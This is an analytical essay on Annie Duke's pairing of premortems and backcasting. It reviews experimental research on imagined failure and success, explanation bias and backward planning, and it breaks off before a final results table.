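# Annie Duke's pairing of backcasting and premortems in How to Decide

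## How Duke's exercise works

Annie Duke is an American author and consultant on decision making. According to her publisher, Penguin Random House, she held a National Science Foundation fellowship in cognitive psychology before she turned to professional poker, and she won more than $4 million in tournaments before she gave up the game in 2012. Her book *How to Decide: Simple Tools for Making Better Choices* (2020) offers exercises for making choices under uncertainty, from job offers to investments. In Nussbaum's interview *Practical Tools for Better Decisions*, Duke says she is translating research for people who don't read academic articles, and that she doesn't think she is saying anything new.

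Duke pairs two exercises in *How to Decide*. In a premortem, people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. In a backcast, as Duke uses the word, they assume that it has already succeeded and explain how. Readers then sort the reasons from both into the Decision Exploration Table, which has columns for failure and success, rows for skill and luck, and a likelihood beside each reason.

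Duke borrowed both names. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem. "Backcasting" first referred to a method of energy planning in which analysts chose a desirable future energy system and worked back to the policies that might produce it. Duke's reference list includes an article on backcasting by John Robinson, who worked on the energy planning method, but her exercise keeps little of the method except reasoning backward from a future outcome.

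### Klein's premortem

Klein described the exercise in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), a short article for the *Harvard Business Review*. He had already been running it for some years. McDermott (2023), who once worked for Klein, remembers him turning a project kickoff in the early 2000s into a discussion of why the project had failed.

In Klein's version, the team first hears the plan, and the leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, everyone works alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally keep to themselves as impolitic. The project manager reads out one reason, each of the others adds a different one, and they continue until every reason is recorded. Afterwards, the manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

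Klein's main worry is that people with well-founded doubts don't voice them during planning. He argues that many projects fail for this reason, and that a premortem makes it safe to speak up. In one session, about software for military air-campaign planners, a team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on certain laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team switched to the shortcut, and Klein reports that the project was highly successful. This is an anecdote picked by the method's inventor, so it doesn't establish whether teams that run premortems do better than teams that don't. It does illustrate the proposed mechanism, in which the exercise gets people to share what they already know.

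Klein's procedure deals with failure only. It also has no deadline, no likelihoods and no division between skill and luck.

### The steps in *How to Decide*

What Got You There's *How to Decide*, a long set of reader's notes on the book, gives the steps as follows:

1. Identify the goal, or the decision under consideration.
2. Choose a reasonable period for reaching the goal or for the decision to play out.
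3. Imagine that it is the day after that period and that you missed the goal. Looking back, list up to five reasons that lay in your own decisions and actions, or in those of your team.
4. List up to five reasons that lay outside your control.
5. Go back to the same imagined day, suppose this time that you reached the goal, and make the same two lists for success.
6. Put all the reasons into the table and estimate how likely each one is.

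"Luck" here covers both chance and the decisions of anyone the planner can't influence, so a competitor's well-planned product launch counts as bad luck. Duke says an effective premortem should produce reasons in both rows. The division works against self-serving attribution, the habit of crediting success to oneself and blaming failure on luck or other people, because each person has to find some of their own mistakes for the failure column and some good luck for the success column. Elsewhere in the book, Duke remarks that people left to themselves notice some of their bad luck and overlook most of their good luck.

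Duke asks people to look back from an imagined date because, she says, those who look forward from the present tend to assume that today's conditions will last, and so see only the nearest obstacles. Both she and Klein cite a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. Duke describes the premortem as a combination of prospective hindsight and mental contrasting, the psychologist Gabriele Oettingen's technique of picturing a wished-for future and then the present obstacles to it.

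A person can do all of this alone. In a team, members write their reasons independently before any discussion, as in Klein's procedure. In Duke's online version for teams, Intent HQ's *Decision Exploration Table*, each person gives at least three and at most five reasons per cell, or 12 to 20 in total. The facilitator follows a companion page, Intent HQ's *Results*, to collate the answers, look for reasons that several people gave, and lead a discussion of each cell that covers where the members' likelihoods differ. Those differences are useful because two colleagues may both list "we hired too slowly" while one thinks it very unlikely and the other expects it.

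Once the table is complete, Duke starts with the most drastic question, whether to modify the goal or change the decision altogether. Those who go ahead then look for ways to make the reasons for failure less likely and the reasons for success more likely. One of her tools for this is the precommitment contract, an advance arrangement that adds a barrier to a harmful choice or removes one from a helpful choice. She also recommends hedges against bad luck. These require some resources up front, reduce the harm if the bad luck comes, and ideally never get used. The online version adds "signposting", or agreeing beforehand on early signals that things are going well or badly.

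The book follows the premortem with a harsher exercise, the Dr. Evil game. Instead of an unintended failure, readers imagine a villain who controls their mind and wants them to fail, but who may use only decisions that look reasonable individually, such as a dieter eating one slice of birthday cake. Duke's remedy is to decide in advance how to handle the whole category of decisions.

### An invented example

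Suppose that a charity wants 40 people to graduate from a new course within 12 months. Its staff imagine the day after the 12 months end, first with fewer than 40 graduates and then with 40 or more. They think that failure has a 30% chance. One reason from each cell might look like this:

| | Failure: fewer than 40 graduates (30%) | Success: 40 or more graduates (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill** (within the charity's control) | Advertising began only weeks before the first class: 50% | Staff telephoned every student who missed a class: 60% |
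| **Luck** (outside its control) | A university launched a free course on the same subject: 20% | A large local employer began recommending the course: 25% |

Using the table, the staff might decide that 12 months is too short and allow 18. If they keep the goal, they can book the advertising now, which makes it harder to put off, and give one colleague two paid hours a week for the telephone calls. They can't control what the university does, but they can pay a tutor to prepare an advanced module that a free beginners' course would be unlikely to cover. They can also agree to review the plan if fewer than 60 people have applied by the end of the third month.

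### What the likelihoods mean

The overall chances of 30% and 70% in the column headings are additions to Duke's table. Her template has a space for the likelihood of each reason but none for the overall chance of failure. Without that overall chance, a likelihood such as 50% beside a reason can mean several different things.

In the example, 50% is the share of failures in which late advertising plays a part: if the charity could live through the year many times and miss its goal in some of them, it would find late advertising in half of those bad years. The chance that the charity both advertises late and fails is much smaller:

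P(late advertising and failure) = P(late advertising, given failure) × P(failure) = 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

So a cause present in half of all failures has only a 15% chance of occurring together with failure. If the charity also advertises late in a fifth of successful years, that adds 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so its overall chance of advertising late is 29%. Someone could correctly enter 50%, 15% or 29% for the same reason in the same cell, depending on which probability they meant.

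Duke's wording doesn't make clear which question she means. In the book's checklist, readers estimate the probability that each item in the table "will happen", which sounds like the 29%. The online version uses the past tense and has members estimate the probability that each factor occurred, as though the failure had already happened, which sounds like the 50%. The placeholder numbers in the online template run from 50% to 70% and add up to 290% in every cell. They can total more than 100% because several causes can contribute to one failure. But they can't all be probabilities that a reason and its outcome both occur. If they were, the 70% entries in the failure and success columns would make each outcome at least 70% likely, which is impossible because only one of them can happen.

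Within a single column, it makes little practical difference whether a team uses the 50% or the 15%. The two differ only by a constant factor, the chance of failure, so a team that ranks its reasons for failure gets the same order with either. The difference matters more when people compare columns. In the example, 60% for the telephone calls looks only a little bigger than 50% for the late advertising, but the calls have a 42% chance of occurring together with success (0.6 × 0.7), while late advertising has a 15% chance of occurring together with failure. The plain chance of an event can mislead even within a column. At least one student is almost certain to drop out in the first week, and this is equally likely in good years and bad ones, so a 95% beside that reason would not help explain why the charity failed.

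The 15% is the most useful figure for deciding how much to spend on a remedy. If the charity makes sure to advertise early, and nothing else gets worse as a result, it can cut its chance of failure by at most 15 percentage points, and by less if some of those years would have gone badly anyway. Teams can avoid this confusion by writing down the overall chance of failure first and agreeing that each likelihood means "given that we failed" or "given that we succeeded".

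### Why Duke pairs the two halves

Duke uses the premortem and the backcast for different purposes. According to the explanation Intent HQ publishes with the team version, the premortem reduces overconfidence, the illusion of control, and other biases that make people expect success too readily. For people who are naturally pessimistic or underconfident, the backcast "evens out the view". Together they are supposed to give an integrated picture of the future.

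Duke had already presented backcasting and premortems as complements in her earlier book, *Thinking in Bets* (2018). In passages that Latimore quotes in *12 great quotes from Annie Duke's "Thinking in Bets"*, she calls the backcast the cheerleader and the premortem the heckler, and says nobody can form a complete picture of the future without both. She also says that the likelihoods of the positive and negative futures must sum to 100%. This rule applies to outcomes, and the column headings in the charity's table follow it, but the reasons in the cells don't have to. She argues that once people see how much of the total probability belongs to bad futures, they lower their estimates of the good ones to a more realistic level.

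Duke has been fairly open about valuing the premortem more than the backcast. The show notes to a podcast interview with her, *Pre-Mortems and Backcasting in Organizational Leadership*, include the line "Pre-mortems are more important than backcasting", which is the host's summary, not a quotation. Duke herself told the Wharton professor Katy Milkman, in an interview published by Knowledge at Wharton, that most of the biases that impede good judgment are too positive, and that naturally positive thinkers should discipline themselves with negative thinking. She compares positive thinking to a paper map, on which every road looks clear, and negative thinking to the navigation app Waze, which warns drivers about closures and accidents. *How to Decide* covers both techniques in a chapter called "The Power of Negative Thinking", which describes the backcast as the premortem's "companion technique".

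If most people are too optimistic, most people don't need the correction the backcast offers, and spending an hour explaining an imagined triumph could plausibly make an optimist even more confident. For optimists, the case for the backcast has to rest on Duke's other argument for it, which is completeness. It may turn up things to do, like the charity's telephone calls, that a list of dangers would miss.

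### Earlier pairings

Other writers paired imagined success with imagined failure before Duke. Farnam Street quotes a version from *Scaling Up Excellence* (2014), by the management scholars Bob Sutton and Huggy Rao. The team imagines that a year has passed and splits into two groups. One group imagines that the effort was a disaster, and the other that it was a roaring success. Working alone, each member lists reasons for the outcome or, better, writes a detailed story of how it happened. The failure group reads its work aloud first, then the success group. The team uses both sets of reasons to improve the plan, or abandons it if the obstacles look overwhelming. Sutton and Rao call the whole exercise a premortem, and Sutton (2018) notes that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman credits Klein with inventing it.

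The important difference from Duke's version is that each person in the two-group exercise explains only one outcome, and the groups share their explanations by reading them aloud. Duke's reader explains both outcomes, one after the other, and so can carry ideas or moods from the first list into the second. Sutton and Rao also argue for handling the outcomes separately, drawing on the organisational theorist Karl Weick's claim that people find it far easier to imagine the detailed causes of a single outcome than to imagine several outcomes and explain each.

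Chip and Dan Heath's *Decisive* (2013) also comes close to Duke's pairing. Oliver's summary of the book lists overconfidence about the future as the last of its four "villains" of decision making, and "Prepare to Be Wrong" as the last of its four steps. That step includes both the premortem and what the Heaths call a "preparade", in which a team imagines that its decision has been a wild success and asks whether it will be ready. For example, a manufacturer doing a preparade would check that it could fill a surge in orders, while one doing Duke's backcast would ask why the orders came.

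## What changes when an outcome is treated as certain

People normally treat past events as certain and future events as uncertain, so if looking back makes events easier to explain, the cause could be either the backward view or the certainty. In "Back to the future" (1989), the experiment that Duke and Klein both cite for prospective hindsight, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington varied the two independently to see which mattered.

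The charity from the earlier example could phrase its question in four ways that differ along the same lines:

| | The outcome is certain | The outcome is only possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Looking forward** | We will miss our target. Why? | We may miss our target. Why might we? |
| **Looking back** | We missed our target. Why? | The year is over and we may have missed our target. Why might we have? |

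Later writers usually say the experiment found that people wrote longer and more specific explanations for events they took as certain, and that it mattered less whether the event was in the past or the future. In *The premortem*, a review of the evidence for the technique, Collins says people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly occurred than when they considered that it might occur. Collins adds that the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

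Time was a weaker factor than certainty, so "mental time travel", the phrase in Duke's online exercise, is a little misleading. If certainty provides most of the benefit, a planner can get most of it by staying in the present and asking why the plan will fail, while one who imagines next year and learns only that the plan *may* have failed gains little. In practice the two are hard to separate, because the past tense is the easiest way to make an outcome feel settled, so Duke's instruction to imagine the day after the deadline is probably a good one. But her explanation for it, that people who look forward assume today's conditions will last, is about time rather than certainty.

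Newer research offers some support for the role of certainty. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) cite work by Terpini and D'Argembeau in which greater uncertainty about the future made people less able to imagine future events vividly. However, that work dealt with a general sense of living in uncertain times, not doubt about one specified outcome.

Time may still affect what kind of explanation people give. Kane, Van Boven and McGraw, in *Prototypical prospection* (2012), suggest that people picture a future event in its most typical form, partly because what actually happened limits how they picture the past. If so, pretending to look back on next year may not help much, since next year has no history to supply untypical details. *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* (1992) had people imagine success or failure in the past, present or future, and concluded that the passage of time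 changes how stable the causes seem. That could affect how people fill in a table that asks them to sort their reasons into skill and luck.

### How the 30% figure changed

The 1989 experiment is the only research that Klein's 2007 article cites. Klein writes that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out that this differs from the finding. To test whether the reasons given for the charity's course were correct, as Klein's claim requires, someone would have to wait until the year was over, establish why it went well or badly, and check which of the staff's reasons had been right. Counting the reasons requires none of these steps.

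Intent HQ's published version of Duke's team exercise includes a promise of "30% more reasons for why something might fail". This is much closer, because it refers to the number of reasons and doesn't claim that they are correct. But the explanation given for the gain is a combination of mental contrasting and mental time travel. The comparison Collins describes is between an event that is certain and one that is possible, and it doesn't involve mental contrasting.

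The figure changed again at the Alliance for Decision Education, a nonprofit that Duke co-founded. According to its *Conducting a Premortem*, people who imagine that an event has already occurred have "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes". This describes a 30% chance instead of a 30% increase, and refers to identifying outcomes instead of the reasons for them. Taken literally, it would make the premortem less accurate than a coin toss, which would correctly predict whether a plan would succeed or fail half the time.

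According to Collins, the study supports the fairly modest claim that people who imagined an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. A team that would otherwise have listed 10 reasons might list 13.

Three more reasons could be very useful if one of them is a serious danger that nobody had noticed, but they could also repeat the first ten or be too far-fetched to act on. More detail has a similar drawback. Suppose that a rival university's free course plays a part in 20% of the charity's failures, and that in half of those cases the university also hires away the charity's best tutor. The fuller story is more vivid and may suggest a better remedy, such as a longer contract for the tutor, but it accounts for only 10% of failures. Adding a detail can make a story less probable but never more probable, even when it makes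 the story more convincing.

### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

A larger problem is that explaining an outcome makes it seem more probable. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed experiments and found that people expressed more confidence that a possibility was true after explaining or imagining it. More recently, Tešić and Hahn called this a consistent finding, citing Koehler among others.

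*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes several of the earlier experiments. In the first, from 1977, people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or given money to the Peace Corps. They came to think the event more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical. In another experiment, a small backcast, people who explained why they might succeed at a set of anagrams then rated their success as more likely. In a study of invented social theories, people were still more confident in the theories a week after explaining them.

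Koehler thinks this happens because people who explain a hypothesis temporarily assume it is true. While they do so, they frame the problem in terms of the hypothesis, search for information that bears on it, and judge the evidence by how well it fits. When they later estimate the probability, they don't fully undo any of this, so they give the other possibilities too little weight. The more common explanation is the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event as likely when examples or arguments for it come easily to mind, as they do for someone who has just written down five reasons for it.

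According to Koehler, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true raises their confidence in it. Klein and Duke both require this, so the certainty that helps people produce reasons should also distort their estimates. A premortem should make failure seem more likely, and a backcast should do the same for success, regardless of the plan's merits.

The premortem's distortion makes failure seem more likely, which is useful for an optimist. But it would also lower the confidence of a team with an excellent plan and a realistic view of its chances. So a drop in confidence after a premortem doesn't by itself show that people have learned something about the plan. They may have found a real weakness, or they may be less confident only because they spent ten minutes assuming that the plan failed.

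### Explaining an alternative

The standard remedy is to have people also explain a different outcome. Hirt and Markman tested this in three experiments, and their results are the best theoretical case for pairing a premortem with a backcast.

In the first, 307 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and then judged how risk-taking relates to success in the job. The case histories were balanced, so they supported no particular answer. On a scale from 1 (a strongly negative relationship) to 13 (a strongly positive one), students who explained nothing averaged 8.2. Those who first explained why risk-takers might make worse firefighters averaged 5.9, and those who explained why they might make better ones averaged 10.1. Groups that explained two different relationships averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, close to the group that explained nothing, and the order of the explanations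 made no difference.

The results don't fit the simplest interpretation, which is that people split the difference between their two explanations. If they did, students who explained a negative relationship and then no relationship should have ended up lower than those who explained a positive relationship and then none, and they didn't. When justifying their answers, students who had explained two relationships were also about as likely to bring up one they hadn't explained as one they had. Hirt and Markman conclude that coming up with a second explanation shows people that the outcome is less predictable than they thought and prompts them to consider other possibilities on their own.

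The third experiment used a real question. In the early summer of 1993, 115 baseball followers read reports on the seven teams in a National League division and estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would win the division. Before estimating, most of them explained an imagined Expos victory, and some then explained a victory by another team.

| What people explained | Average estimate that the Expos would win |
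|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

Explaining an Expos victory raised the team's apparent chances by 23 percentage points, and explaining a plausible alternative removed all or most of that increase. Explaining a victory by the Florida Marlins, a first-season team that almost nobody thought could win, made no significant difference.

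If each half of Duke's exercise makes the outcome it imagines seem more likely, doing both should cancel much of that effect, and people still keep the reasons they collected. This is a better argument for the pairing than Duke's own remark that the backcast helps pessimists, because it applies to everyone.

In these experiments, a successful remedy returned people's estimates to the level of those who had done no exercise. That is good if the original estimate was sensible. But if a team was overconfident to begin with, explaining both outcomes could leave it just as overconfident, whereas a premortem alone might have lowered its confidence.

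An optimistic planner may also have done half of the exercise already, because drawing up a plan in effect means explaining how it will succeed. A backcast mostly repeats that explanation, while a premortem adds a second one. Hirt and Markman cite earlier studies in which considering the opposite of one's own view reduced overconfidence, even without rehearsing that view first. The argument for pairing is stronger for someone who has no settled view yet, or who has just done a premortem and needs to estimate the chance of failure.

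The second outcome doesn't have to be the opposite of the first. In Hirt and Markman's second experiment, 548 students read about two fictional high-school football teams, and some explained both a narrow win and a convincing win by the same team. Compared with students who explained nothing, they remembered a larger share of facts that favoured that team, but their predictions were not biased towards it. This suggests that a group could reduce the distortion from a premortem by imagining two different failures, such as a course that misses its target by two students and one that collapses in the first month. The group would then not need a backcast to reduce the distortion, so the reason to add one would be the useful reasons it produces.

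The Marlins result may matter most in practice. A team that finds failure absurd can complete the steps of a premortem and remain as confident as before. How plausible failure seems depends on the person as well as the plan, so premortems may help the most overconfident teams least.

Other studies found only a partial remedy. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, describe an earlier experiment by Craig Anderson, whose firefighter materials Hirt and Markman borrowed. Explaining the opposite relationship reduced the bias there too, but people still leaned towards the relationship they had explained first. Anderson found that having people explain both possibilities before they saw any evidence worked equally well, which is encouraging for an exercise done before a plan begins.

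In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) expected people who learned the result of a psychology study, with or without an explanation, to find it less surprising and more likely to replicate. They found little sign of either effect in experiments with 112 online workers and 166 students. They suspect this was because everyone had explained an alternative result before giving a rating. They may be right, but the experiments can't confirm it without a group that skipped this step.

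In Litchfield and Fan's own experiments, participants read about a fast-food chain whose employees kept stealing food, then had to work out what was going on without a list of possible answers. Writing several explanations made people more willing to delay action while they looked for information. But it could also make them feel that they had enough good explanations and didn't need more data. A team that has filled every cell of Duke's table could easily feel the same way, even though it has collected only its own guesses.

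### When a long list backfires

In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz (2004) found that listing more reasons for an outcome can make it seem more or less likely, depending on how hard the reasons are to produce. A team therefore can't predict from the length of its list alone which way the list will shift its estimate.

The study involved 227 psychology students who were taking a real exam. Some answered questions 28 days before the exam, some a few minutes before it, and some just after they learned their grades. Within each group, some students listed either three or 12 things that might lead them to do well, others listed three or 12 that might lead them to do poorly, and the rest listed nothing. Students who already knew their grades listed what might have led to each result. Thinking of three things was easy, but thinking of 12 was hard, and students asked for 12 managed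 about ten on average.

Four weeks before the exam, students who listed nothing rated their likelihood of success at 8.2 on an 11-point scale. Those who listed three ways to fail gave 6.9, as one would expect, but those who listed 12 ways to succeed gave almost the same rating, 7.0. A few minutes before the exam, the rating among students who listed nothing had dropped to 7.0. Listing three ways to succeed raised it to 8.2, and listing 12 ways to fail raised it to 8.0.

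Sanna and Schwarz attribute this to the difficulty of making the list. A student who struggles to find a tenth way to fail concludes that failure can't be very likely, despite having already written down nine. Munnich and colleagues describe a similar result from 2002 about a historical war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who gave two thoughts about how the war might have ended differently found the alternative more likely, while people who had to give ten found it less likely.

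The exam study also came closer than the others to measuring accuracy. Students estimated when they would finish studying and how much time they would spend on it, and the researchers averaged the two answers in days. Four weeks before the exam, students who listed nothing predicted 4.4 days, while students questioned just before the exam reported an actual figure of 0.3. Those who listed three ways to fail predicted 1.1, and those who listed 12 ways to succeed predicted 1.4. Listing three ways to succeed produced a prediction of 4.7, close to that of students who listed nothing, which fits the idea that people planning far ahead are already thinking about success. Listing a few ways to fail therefore made students more realistic about their studying, although they were still too optimistic.

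These students only considered what *might* lead to each result. None of them assumed that it had happened, and none listed reasons for both outcomes, so the experiment tests the effect of listing reasons and not Duke's full exercise. The list lengths are still uncomfortably close to hers. *How to Decide* asks for up to five reasons in each cell, which allows ten for failure, about as many as the students produced when asked for 12. Readers can stop sooner if they run out of reasons. The team version sets a minimum of three per cell, and Klein asks for every reason people can think of, so both are more likely to push someone to the point where reasons are hard to find. Team members also hear one another's reasons without having to think of them, and the exam study doesn't show whether a long list has the same effect when other people wrote most of it.

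## What imagined failure and imagined success each do

Few experiments have tested premortems. Most measured people's confidence in a plan, and fewer measured the quality of their ideas or their later performance. Research on imagined success is harder to apply to Duke's exercise because much of it covers techniques that only resemble her backcast.

### Premortems and confidence

In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. According to Collins, students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed its cons, or its pros and cons.

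A list of cons also focuses on what could go wrong, so the extra loss of confidence probably comes from treating the failure as certain. The research on explanation suggests this could happen whether the plan was good or bad, so the result doesn't show that the premortem made students more realistic. The students also regained some confidence when they went on to think of solutions, and the premortem group regained the most. Klein and Duke both end the exercise by looking for remedies, so a team that follows their instructions may finish it more confident than the first result suggests.

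In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) compared imagined failure with imagined success. They showed 53 students a notice from a university's IT department that gave everyone five days to change their email password after a possible security breach. The students rated their confidence that this plan would succeed. Some then explained why it had completely failed (a premortem), some explained why it had completely succeeded (a "promortem", in effect a backcast), and the rest did an unrelated task. When they rated the plan again, only the premortem group differed from the group that had done the unrelated task.

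The backcast had no detectable effect on confidence, perhaps because people who read a plan already assume it will work. But each group had only about 18 students, so a modest rise could easily have gone unnoticed. In a second experiment, with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between those who did a premortem alone and those who did it in a group, which is mildly encouraging for readers of Duke who work alone.

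### Ideas and performance

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) tested whether premortems produce better ideas. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics, who didn't know which method a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. Risks that scored above 70 on both counted as "quality" risks.

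Collins reports that the premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at naming the dangers that the people on that project had missed. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring foresight, because it compares people's reasons with what actually went wrong. But it covers a single historical case, and 101 people make only about 20 teams. The advantage also may not have extended to everything the researchers measured. Gallop's dissertation on the same research, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, describes the premortem as superior in "three of the hypothesis tests".

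Brainstorming may also have been a fairly weak comparison. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which groups that brainstormed produced fewer unique ideas than people who worked separately. Klein's procedure starts with everyone writing alone, so a premortem could beat brainstorming even if imagining failure made no difference. Asking people for the worst-case scenario is a tougher comparison, because it also makes them think about failure but doesn't tell them that it has happened. When 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. When 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons.

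The best evidence on performance comes from a field experiment with 52 Army cadets, who worked in teams through six timed challenges. They used a premortem on half of the challenges and a standard military method of checking plans on the other half. With the premortem, teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the task. Their results improved, but fouls on a challenge course are very different from the outcome of a year-long project.

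In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) studied projects that lasted a year. Ten teams of game developers, 68 people in all, did premortems early on and came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent it. Many of the reasons involved games being too complex, with too many levels or branching paths, yet few teams cut their designs back. Because all ten teams did the exercise, the study can't show whether premortems helped, but it does show that people can identify a problem and write down a solution without acting on it.

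### Who gets the blame

After *How to Decide* came out, Duke helped run a much larger comparison of imagined failure and imagined success, and the results raised doubts about the premortem. The poster *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) describes three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. In the main studies, 937 people predicted NBA playoff results, 708 made fantasy football predictions, and 615 set themselves a health goal. The 85 people in the pilot solved anagrams.

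Each study compared three of four conditions. In the premortem, people imagined a bad outcome and gave at least two reasons for it. In the preparade, they did the same for a good outcome. The word "preparade" comes from the Heaths, but this exercise is closer to Duke's backcast than to the Heaths' version. The other two conditions were a "preflection", in which people imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, and a control group that did none of these exercises. Participants also had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing their prediction.

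People who did a premortem were less confident than the others, especially those who did a preparade. The poster describes this as reducing overconfidence, but it compares the groups' confidence with each other, not with their eventual results. Part of the gap may also come from the preparade making people more confident.

The second finding was that people who imagined failing tended to excuse themselves in advance, a form of self-serving attribution. After a premortem, a larger share of the reasons people gave were outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, again especially compared with a preparade.

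The difference between the groups suggests that at least one of them judged the causes unfairly, but we can't tell from it whether the premortem group was the more biased one. Someone who predicts the NBA playoffs badly may well have been unlucky with a star player's injury, while someone who predicts them well has probably been lucky too, and may be wrong to credit their knowledge of basketball. External reasons can also be useful, since people can prepare for bad luck that they can't prevent.

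A more serious problem for both exercises is that neither affected whether people acted to improve their results. If blaming luck made people lazier, or losing confidence made them more careful, it didn't show up here. Bø, Sjåstad and Norman (2021), in *Working for the Best or Bracing for the Worst?*, found something similar with a simpler manipulation. In two experiments with 1,349 people, they asked participants to focus on either an exam result they wanted or one they wanted to avoid, and found no significant difference in their willingness to plan their studying. These tasks were brief, and a team that spends an afternoon on a premortem and assigns someone to each remedy might behave differently.

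The skill and luck rows of Duke's table may remedy the blame problem. Participants in these studies could give any reasons, including two pieces of bad luck, whereas Duke's readers must also look for their own mistakes.

People can fill in a cell without believing what they write, though. The charity's director might write "we advertised too late", give it a likelihood of 5%, and then give the rival university 60%. People also decide for themselves what counts as luck. If an advertising agency does a poor job, the director may put that in the luck row and overlook the decision to hire the agency. A colleague who compares the likelihoods, or asks who made the original choice, has a reasonable chance of catching both problems.

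Like Keysor and colleagues, Gandhi and her co-authors gave each person only one exercise. The poster reports no condition that combined the premortem with the preparade or used Duke's table. Explaining both outcomes might lead people to judge the causes more evenly. It might equally produce the full self-serving pattern, in which they blame failure on bad luck and credit success to their own talent. If so, the skill and luck rows would do more to correct the bias than the pairing does. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022) also published the work in the *Academy of Management Proceedings*, but a full journal article doesn't appear to have followed.

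### Enjoying a success and explaining one

Duke takes her main argument against imagining success from the research of Gabriele Oettingen, the psychologist who developed mental contrasting. A dieter using that technique might imagine feeling fit on a summer holiday, and then imagine the biscuits she eats in front of the television every evening.

Mental contrasting differs from both halves of Duke's exercise. In a premortem, people imagine that they have already failed and don't picture success. In a backcast, they imagine that they have succeeded, but they explain what caused the success rather than what might prevent it. Mental contrasting doesn't require people to treat either outcome as certain.

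Duke's order also differs from that of mental contrasting. Her readers explain failure before success, which is closer to the "reverse contrasting" that researchers sometimes use as a comparison condition. In *The Self-Regulation of Conformity*, for example, one group imagined the obstacle before the best outcome. Someone who wanted the pairing to work like mental contrasting would do the backcast first.

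The evidence for mental contrasting is mixed. For *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit by linking obstacles of reality with instrumental behavior*, a 2012 study by Kappes and colleagues, FORRT lists one replication, from 2026, and classifies it as failed. Among people with low expectations of success, those who did mental contrasting didn't differ significantly from those who did an irrelevant task.

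In a 2021 episode of Charles Schwab's podcast *Choiceology*, Duke illustrated Oettingen's work with a weight-loss study. As she told it, half of the participants imagined that they had lost the weight and that their friends had noticed how good they looked. The researchers told the other half to imagine that things had gone badly, and this group lost an average of 26 pounds more.

The study she describes appears to be Oettingen and Wadden (1991), *Expectation, Fantasy, and Weight Loss*, but it was quite different from her description. It involved 25 women on a year-long weight-loss programme. The researchers randomly assigned the women to one of two diets and never told them what kind of future to imagine. Before the programme began, each woman rated how likely she was to reach her goal weight. She also wrote endings to four unfinished stories, then rated how positive or negative her thoughts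 had been. In one story, she has just completed the programme and is waiting to meet an old friend.

The women whose fantasies were more negative did tend to lose more weight. But this is a correlation in a very small group, with data on only 20 women after a year. Women who had negative fantasies may also have differed in other ways, such as having failed at more diets. The article doesn't report a 26-pound gap, and it has no pair of groups like Duke's to compare.

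The study also complicates Duke's argument, because once the researchers took fantasies into account, women who *expected* to succeed lost more weight after a year than women who didn't. Women with pleasant fantasies but low expectations did worst, while among optimists the fantasies made no difference. A premortem encourages people to imagine difficulties, but it also lowers their confidence. If these relationships are causal, which this study can't establish, imagining difficulties would do little for an optimist, and the loss of confidence could do harm.

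What the women said afterwards gives the premortem some support. Those with negative fantasies had used them to prepare for temptations and rehearse what they would do. Oettingen and Wadden contrast them with the women who seemed to daydream that the weight would come off without effort.

A backcast differs from that daydream because it requires people to explain how a success came about, not just picture having it. If the charity's staff ask why 40 students graduated, they may think of calling the ones who miss a class, but they learn nothing about how to fill the seats by imagining the applause at a graduation ceremony. Oettingen's findings on fantasy are therefore weak evidence against the backcast, although they are a good reason to reject any answer that describes how success feels instead of what caused it.

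### Planning backward from a goal

Research on backward planning provides some better evidence on imagined success. People who plan backward start with the last step before a goal and work back to the present. This produces a sequence of steps, while a backcast produces a set of causes, some of them lucky. But both start at the end, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?* suggests that starting there leads people to presume they succeeded.

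In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) tested in four experiments whether the method helps people predict when they will finish something. In the first, 232 students planned how to get ready for an imaginary date at 8 p.m. Backward planners expected to be ready 31 minutes early, compared with 43 minutes for forward planners and 45 for students who could plan in any order. Backward planners also made more cautious predictions about an imaginary essay and their own real projects.

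The fourth experiment tracked when people finished real projects. The table shows averages, in days before the deadline, for the 125 people who had finished by the follow-up.

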